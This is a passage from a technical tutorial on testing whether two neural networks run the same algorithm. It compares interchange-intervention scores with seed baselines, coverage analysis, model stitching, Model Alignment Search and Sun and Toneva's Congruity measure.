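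### Networks that differ only in their random seed

An experimenter can also set the margin by training several copies of network A that differ only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. They fit an alignment map to each copy and measure how often each pair of copies disagrees on matched interventions. If A and B disagree no more often than these pairs do, B is no further from A on this measure than another training run of A would be.

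Using networks trained from different seeds as the reference group assumes that they all run the same algorithm. If some seeds lead to one algorithm and some to another, the group will contain large disagreements, and almost any network will fall within its range. A wide spread or two separate clusters within the group would be a warning. A narrow spread doesn't prove that the networks share an algorithm, because they could all differ in ways that the interventions never test.

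Part of the disagreement comes from the maps. The two copies of the hand-built network had identical weights but disagreed on most interventions under different maps. The experimenter should therefore also refit the map several times on a single network. If refitting alone produces 4% disagreement, then 4% disagreement between two networks is no evidence that they work differently.

Training copies takes little compute for small networks but often too much for large language models. Checkpoints from one training run are a poor substitute, because they share their initial weights and most of their training.

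### Matching on part of the inputs

A middling score may be an average over inputs where H fits and inputs where it doesn't. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an analysis is mostly right or that H is completely misleading. They propose reporting both the IIA and the share of inputs that the explanation covers.

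They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. For each candidate causal model, they looked for a large set of inputs on which swaps reached a chosen IIA. They assigned the remaining inputs to the input-output model, which always fits. They also combined candidates, so that one causal model could cover some inputs and a second the others.

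In the tenth layer, at a required IIA of 1, no single candidate covered more than about half the inputs, though two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. Lowering the requirement to 0.80 made every candidate cover all the inputs, even though the network and the candidates had not changed.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* gives an example of a middling score that came from a missing variable, not from random noise. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. At one location, an alignment for the final answer scored 0.78. They then grouped the inputs so that at least 98% of the pairs in the main group passed swaps in both directions. In that group, "o₁ and o₂" was nearly always false, which makes the answer equal to o₃. Swaps usually succeeded within each of the two groups and usually failed between them.

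But selecting inputs can again let an alignment that does nothing score well. In another experiment, the researchers searched Llama's activations for a representation of the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two cities with the same language should change nothing, so an alignment with no effect would do about as well. The researchers concluded that the alignment did not represent language in general.

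Suppose that networks A and B each match H perfectly on 60% of inputs. The two sets of inputs may be the same, or they may share only 20% of all inputs. A swap uses a base input and a source input, and the match applies to both networks only if both inputs lie in the overlap. If the base and source are drawn independently, the shared match covers between 4% and 36% of swaps. The networks could have the same IIA and coverage and still use different methods on most inputs. For example, when adding three numbers, A might add the first two as a separate step only when the first number is small, and B only when it is large.

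The experimenter therefore has to compare which inputs each network matches H on, as well as how many. If A and B match H on almost the same inputs, this is some evidence that they also do the same thing as each other on the remaining inputs. It is not conclusive, because some inputs may be hard for any network.

### A worked decision

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, are both trained on hierarchical equality. An engineer wants to use experiments on A to predict how B responds to swaps of B₁, and can tolerate wrong predictions on up to 5% of the swaps that should change the answer.

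Before looking at any scores, the engineer decides to fit rotations to the first layer of both networks, with eight dimensions per variable, and draws one set of 4,000 held-out swaps to use on both. The swaps are balanced for both equalities, and half of them should change the answer.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (ceiling) | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Highest floor, from an untrained network | 0.58 | 0.61 |
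| IIA on all 4,000 swaps | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| Rescaled IIA | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Errors on the 2,000 swaps that should change the answer | 20 (1.0%) | 70 (3.5%) |
| Upper confidence limit for this error rate | 1.5% | 4.4% |

Both scores are far above their floors and close to their ceilings. The observed error rates add up to 4.5%, which is within the 5% margin, but their upper limits add up to 5.9%, so the scores don't establish the agreement that the engineer needs. At the same error rates, it would take more than 12,000 swaps of this kind to bring the sum of the upper limits below 5%.

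The engineer can learn more from the existing runs by comparing the outputs case by case. Both networks fail on 15 swaps, A alone fails on 5, and B alone fails on 55. Since there are only two possible answers, the networks give the same wrong answer when both fail, so they disagree on 60 of the 2,000 swaps, or 3.0%. The upper confidence limit for this rate is below 4%, even after a correction for running a second test on the same data, so the networks pass the equivalence test.

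For comparison, the engineer trains five copies of A with new seeds. The ten pairs of copies disagree on 1.6% to 4.1% of the same swaps, so the disagreement between A and B is within the normal range for retraining.

The engineer then checks where the 60 disagreements occur. The networks disagree on 48 of the 100 swaps whose base has nearly equal third and fourth objects, and on 0.6% of the rest. The engineer decides to use A to predict B's response to swaps of B₁, except on bases where those two objects are nearly equal. Because this exception came from looking at the results, the engineer tests it on a new set of swaps before relying on it.

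## Is it better to compare the two networks directly?

In the worked decision, the two IIA scores could not establish the agreement the engineer needed, but comparing the two networks' outputs case by case could. That comparison still relied on H and on two separately fitted alignment maps. Other methods compare the networks directly. One moves part of one network's state into the other and checks whether it has the right effect there. Another measures whether the two networks' states differ more than the states of two variants of a single network do.

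### Model stitching

An early test of this kind is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used on image classifiers in 2015 and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revisited in 2021. The experimenter runs network A up to some layer, passes its activations through a linear map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of network B. Only the map is trained. If the combined network does the task about as well as B alone, the two layers joined by the map count as similar.

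A good result shows that A's activations contain enough information for the task, and that a linear map can turn them into something B can use. It doesn't show that A and B use the information in the same way. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith et al. (2025) stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks, on different kinds of data, into networks trained on handwritten digits or photographs. Even clustered random noise worked in place of the first network's activations. Suppose the noise comes in ten clusters, one for each digit. The map then only has to send each cluster to a state that the second network classifies as the matching digit, even though no computation produced the noise.

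*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) found that stitching is also too lenient for the counting networks that Grant and colleagues had studied. Stitching scored almost perfectly even with maps of rank 2, which reduce a state vector to two numbers before building a state for the other network. Two numbers are enough because a counting network's next steps depend only on how many responses it has left to produce and whether it is still reading input. The rest of the two networks' states could be completely different without lowering the score.

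### Why one direction is not enough

The pairs and copying networks show what a one-way test can miss. Both match "both equalities" exactly when objects are 0 or 1. The pairs network stores B₁ in h₁ and h₂, which are (0, 0) for an equal pair and (1, 0) or (0, 1) for an unequal one. The copying network stores B₁ in its copies of x₁ and x₂. Suppose we move the two numbers that store B₁ from one network to the other unchanged.

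The transfer from the pairs network to the copying network always works. The copying network's detectors correctly treat (0, 0) as an equal pair and (1, 0) and (0, 1) as unequal pairs. In the other direction, an equal source pair (1, 1) sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1. The pairs network adds them, gets a distance of 2, and continues as if the pair were unequal. The table gives the share of swaps of B₁ that produce H's answer, with bases and sources drawn evenly.

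| Source network | Target network | Correct swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Pairs | 1.00 |
| Copying | Copying | 1.00 |
| Pairs | Copying | 1.00 |
| Copying | Pairs | 0.75 |

No linear map works for every input in the last direction. The pairs network uses only the sum of h₁ and h₂, so the map would have to supply a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. This sum must be 0 for (1, 1), so the two weights must add to 0. Either (1, 0) or (0, 1) then gives a negative distance, and the network's output is wrong when the second pair is also unequal.

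The shared-model test uses only the first two rows and gives a perfect match. Stitching from the pairs network to the copying network would also give a perfect match. Only the fourth row shows that just one of the networks has already compared the two objects at this point.

### Model Alignment Search

Model Alignment Search (MAS) tests all four directions at once. It extends DAS to two networks, with one trained rotation for each. For networks A and B, training repeats these steps:

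1. Choose which network is the target and which is the source. They can be the same network.
2. Run the two on different inputs, and stop each run at a randomly chosen token.
3. Multiply each state vector by its own network's matrix, which is a rotation combined with a single scaling factor.
4. Overwrite a fixed set of dimensions in the target's rotated vector with those of the source.
5. Undo the target's rotation and let the target network continue.
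6. Compare the tokens it produces with the tokens that should follow, and adjust the rotations to reduce the error.

Write a for the state of target A, b for the state of source B, and D for the matrix that keeps only the exchanged dimensions. Steps 3 to 5 then amount to

new state of A = R_A⁻¹ ( (1 − D) R_A a + D R_B b )

Each training step averages the error over all four directions: A to A, B to B, A to B and B to A. Because R_A is used in three of them, it can't be fitted to just one. Grant trains on 10,000 interventions, then measures IIA in each direction on new ones and reports the lowest of the four scores.

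In the "full" version of MAS, the tokens that should follow are whatever the source network would have produced next, so the experimenter needs no H. Grant set up this version for pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter language models fine-tuned on toxic or harmless text, with the models' own generated text as the labels.

In the single-variable version, H supplies the tokens. Suppose the target network has read three items and given one response, so it has two responses left. The source network has read five items and is still reading. If the swap transfers only the count, the target should stay in its response phase and give exactly five more responses.

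The single-variable version includes the shared-model test. Its A-to-A and B-to-B directions are ordinary interchange interventions scored against H, except that the same rotations must also work for transfers between the networks. The worst-direction score is therefore good only if both networks score well against H and the transfers succeed in both directions. The score also still depends on the experimenter's choice of H.

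### What transfers between networks that count

The count transfers between GRUs trained on the standard counting task from different random seeds. It doesn't transfer when one of the GRUs was trained on the same-token version of the task, where items and responses are the same token. This fits the low score that DAS gave the counter in same-token GRUs. However, a linear map trained in only one direction does transfer the count between two same-token GRUs.

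Grant offers a possible explanation using an imaginary network with three coordinates. The first, z, grows with each item read, and the second grows with each response. The network stops when these two reach a curved boundary. The third, x, has no effect on the output, but the number of responses remaining equals 2z − x. For example, if x is the total number of items and responses so far, then after five items and two responses, 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 responses remain. A one-way map can compute this number and put the other network in the state it would have after reading three items. But neither network has a separate part that controls how many responses remain, so the swaps within each network fail. Grant does not claim to have shown that the trained GRUs work this way.

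The most important result for the shared-model test comes from recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks. After seven items, the standard task requires seven responses, a modulo task requires three (the remainder after division by 4), and a rounding task requires six (the nearest multiple of 3). Networks trained on such tasks each match a causal model with one number variable, which works like the counter in Up-Down, but Grant found that values of this variable transfer poorly from one network to another.

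This can happen even when each match is perfect. A network for the modulo task could store only the count's remainder after division by 4, so that it is in the same state after two items as after six. H has a full counter, but changing it from 2 to 6 doesn't change H's output either, because both counts lead to the same responses however many items follow. The network would therefore have an IIA of 1.00 for a counter it doesn't have. If we moved its state after two items into a network for the standard task, the map between the networks would have to recover whether the count was 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. With counts from 1 to 20 equally likely, no map could be right more than one time in five.

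Transfer could also be poor because both networks store the full count but arrange the numbers differently, for example along a line in one and around a curve in the other. An experimenter could check by training a probe to tell 2 from 6 in the modulo network. If the probe succeeds, that network does store the information, and transfer is poor because the two networks encode it differently.

Number values sometimes transfer between very different tasks. Grant also trained GRUs on chains of additions and subtractions in which the first number gives how many operations will follow, so the networks must track both the running total and the number of operations left. The count from the standard task could be exchanged more successfully with the number of operations left than with the running total. Restricting the running total to the same range, 1 to 10, improved its scores, but they remained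 lower. Grant considers this consistent with the GRUs using one kind of number for counting and another for arithmetic. The shared-model test couldn't have shown this difference, because a causal model treats all variables with the values 1 to 10 alike.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Two transformers trained on the counting task from different seeds reached an IIA of only 0.087 when Grant exchanged their states after the first layer. Correlational measures, which check without any intervention whether two networks place the same inputs close together, gave much higher scores for the same layer. Representational similarity analysis gave 0.78 and centred kernel alignment gave 0.96. The two transformers had organised their activations alike, but the vector at a single token had little effect on what came next.

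This is because these transformers keep no running count, as Grant and colleagues had already found. They do share the value of each token, and exchanging that value at the input layer gave an IIA of 0.961.

The transformer also differs from the GRU in that it keeps no running count. The four directions include swaps within the transformer, so the worst score stays low however well the GRU does. In this case, the low score reflects a real difference in method.

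A stepwise version of MAS replaces the vectors of all tokens up to the chosen one, so it can also transfer information between networks that reread their history. It tests something different, because replacing a transformer's whole history can succeed even if the transformer has no counter.

### Equivalent if every implementation is shared

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to establish that two networks run the same algorithm without having to specify the algorithm. They call a high-level causal model an interpretation, and they call any network it abstracts an implementation of that interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

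The word "every" is needed because one network can match several unrelated causal models. Sun and Toneva give a general construction that runs two networks side by side and averages their outputs. If the two networks solve the same task, the combined network implements the causal models of both, so one shared implementation doesn't show that two causal models are equivalent. For example, the pairs network implements "left equality" and "both equalities", but the left-first network implements only "left equality", so these two causal models are not equivalent.

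For approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. The first step is to measure the distance from each network in the first set to the nearest network in the second, and take the largest of these distances. The second step does the same from the second set to the first, and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results. If networks were points on a line, with one set at 0 and 1 and the other at 0 and 5, the first step would give 1 and the second 4, so the distance would be 4.

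### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. In each network, find components that don't matter for the task, such as attention heads whose removal leaves the output unchanged.
2. Make variants of each network by altering these components. Every variant should still run the same algorithm.
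3. Draw two variants of A and one of B, and record their internal states on the same inputs.
4. Measure the distance between two networks' states by how badly a linear map turns one into the other, taking the worse of the two directions.
5. Note whether the two variants of A are at least as close to each other as A is to B.
6. Do the same with the roles of A and B reversed, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

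Let p_A be the share of trials in which A's variants are closer to each other than to B, and p_B the corresponding share for B. Then

Congruity = 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|

If the variants of A and B are indistinguishable, both shares are about one half and Congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closest to its own variants, both shares are 1 and Congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a Congruity of 0.3.

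This formula has a weakness. Suppose the variants of A are nearly identical, while those of B lie far apart in a ring around them. A is then always closest to its own variants, so p_A is 1. Each variant of B is usually closer to A than to another variant of B, so p_B is near 0. Congruity is again close to 1, although no variant of B is near the variants of A in the sense that the Hausdorff distance requires. Reporting p_A and p_B separately would reveal this.

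Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that relate the distance between interpretations to the distance between the networks' representations, meaning their internal states layer by layer. According to the upper bound, two interpretations are no further apart than the sum of three things:

- the spread of each one's implementations, measured as the largest distance between any two of them
- the distance between the two networks' representations
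- a slack term, which grows if the networks' outputs differ, if a linear map can't recover the outputs from the representations or the representations from the outputs, or if the representations leave out part of the circuit

Similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only if the implementations of each causal model differ little from one another. Implementations of a coarse causal model differ greatly, so the bound allows almost any distance.

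Under the lower bound, if the representations are further apart than part of this slack can explain, the interpretations must differ by at least the excess, divided by a number that grows with the representations' sensitivity to small changes in the circuit. But as stated, this bound never rules anything out. The paper's definition requires each network's representations to be close to a linear function of its outputs, and the two networks' outputs to be close to each other. A lemma in the appendix shows that the representations then can't be further apart than the slack, so the excess is never above zero. The evidence for Congruity is mainly experimental.

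### Six ways to check a permutation

In the most controlled experiment, the task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts are equal.

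They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 more to implement it, with 2 to 6 layers and internal vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 trained transformers were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguishes them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

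The middle figure is useful because two algorithms that both sort the list share a step. A pass-or-fail test or a shared-model test that used only one of the four sorting models would lose this information. The varied sizes make it unlikely that Congruity was detecting similar architectures.

However, the correct answers in this experiment come from a method close to the one under discussion. The 100 networks count as implementations of an algorithm because they were trained to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled transformer does. The experiment therefore shows that Congruity agrees with this criterion, but not whether the criterion identifies networks with the same algorithm.

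### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment used GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on indirect-object identification, the naming task from earlier sections. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unused heads with the outputs those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped.

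Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, compared with 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. Sun and Toneva conclude that anyone who wants to understand how Pythia 2.8B does this task can study Pythia 160M instead. That would save a lot of work, since circuits are much easier to find in small models.

These scores agree with the earlier findings, but they are weaker evidence than the permutation results. Models within a family share their training data and general design as well as their circuit, and there are only two families, so congruity might reflect the family rather than the algorithm. Two pairs also broke the pattern. Pythia 160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can only suggest a reason for these exceptions.

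They also compared tasks within GPT-2, where nobody could write down a complete H. Congruity between naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text was 0.48. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or ended a sentence, because predicting those tokens depends heavily on grammar. When the next token was an article or preposition, congruity was about average.

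### Why the level of detail still has to be fixed

Sun and Toneva prove that no sensible definition of equivalence can avoid the question of how detailed the comparison should be, even one like Congruity that needs no H. If two networks counted as equivalent whenever they matched at at least one level of detail, the experimenter could always choose the input-output model, and any two networks with the same outputs would be equivalent.

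Requiring a complete one-to-one translation between the two networks' states doesn't help either if any translation is allowed. Lists of ten real numbers, for example, can be paired one-to-one with single real numbers. So if each network has at least one unused component, a translation can store the entire state of one network in the unused component of the other. The two then count as relabelled versions of each other, even if they work differently.

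In Congruity, the choice of which components to alter sets the level at which the networks are compared. Altering only a few minor components keeps the variants close together, so even a small difference between A and B lowers the score. Altering more components spreads the variants out, so larger differences no longer lower it. The score also depends on how often each kind of variant is drawn, just as approximate matches depended on which network state was chosen for a value of H. Two researchers could therefore get different Congruity scores for the same networks without either making a mistake.

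### What the direct methods cost

Both direct methods can find a difference between networks that differ only in how they encode a variable. For example, two networks might count in the same way, but one stores the number as a length along one direction and the other uses a separate direction for each number. No rotation turns the first encoding into the second, so the transfer fails under MAS. Congruity has the same problem because it measures distance with linear maps. Sun and Toneva reply that one can first transform the states with a more complex fixed function, but then the experimenter must decide how complex to make it, as with alignment maps. The shared-model test handles such differences better because each network has its own map, which can account for how that network stores the variable.

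MAS also examines the state only at the chosen place, so two networks that compute the same value there in different ways can still get a perfect score. So MAS, like the shared-model test, doesn't establish reading (c).

Congruity covers more of the network but requires the experimenter to know which parts matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because the experimenter only has to identify components that are individually unimportant. But two attention heads may compensate for each other, so that the answer changes only if both are removed. Altering both would then produce a variant that no longer runs the original algorithm. The experimenter should at least check that each variant still gives the same outputs.

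MAS requires interventions in both networks, which may not be possible when one is a brain or a model for which only recorded activations are available. When Grant trained the rotations using interventions in only one network, they didn't work for swaps into the other. Grant recovered much of the lost performance by adding a second training goal, which pulls each altered state of the inaccessible network towards a recorded state in which the variables have the intended values. The experimenter still can't confirm the result without intervening in that network at least once.

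### Which test to use

The shared-model test is still the better choice when the aim is to say what the networks compute. A high MAS score for the full state, or a high Congruity, doesn't show which algorithm the networks use, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone can't identify an interpretation. Someone who has to explain or check a network's method still needs an H for at least one of the two. The shared-model test also takes less work for large collections of networks.

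A direct test is better when the aim is to transfer something from one network to the other. A high IIA in each network is weak evidence that an edit found in A will work in B, whereas MAS tests a transfer of the same kind. Congruity and the full version of MAS are also the only options here for tasks whose algorithm nobody can write down.

Experimenters should run both tests if they can, because the results are most informative when they disagree. High scores against H combined with poor transfer mean that the networks differ in some way H leaves out, possibly only in how they encode information. A probe for the missing information, or a more flexible map between the networks, can help show whether the difference is only in the encoding. Low scores against H combined with good transfer of the full state suggest that the networks share something that H describes badly, so the next step is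 to look for a better causal model.
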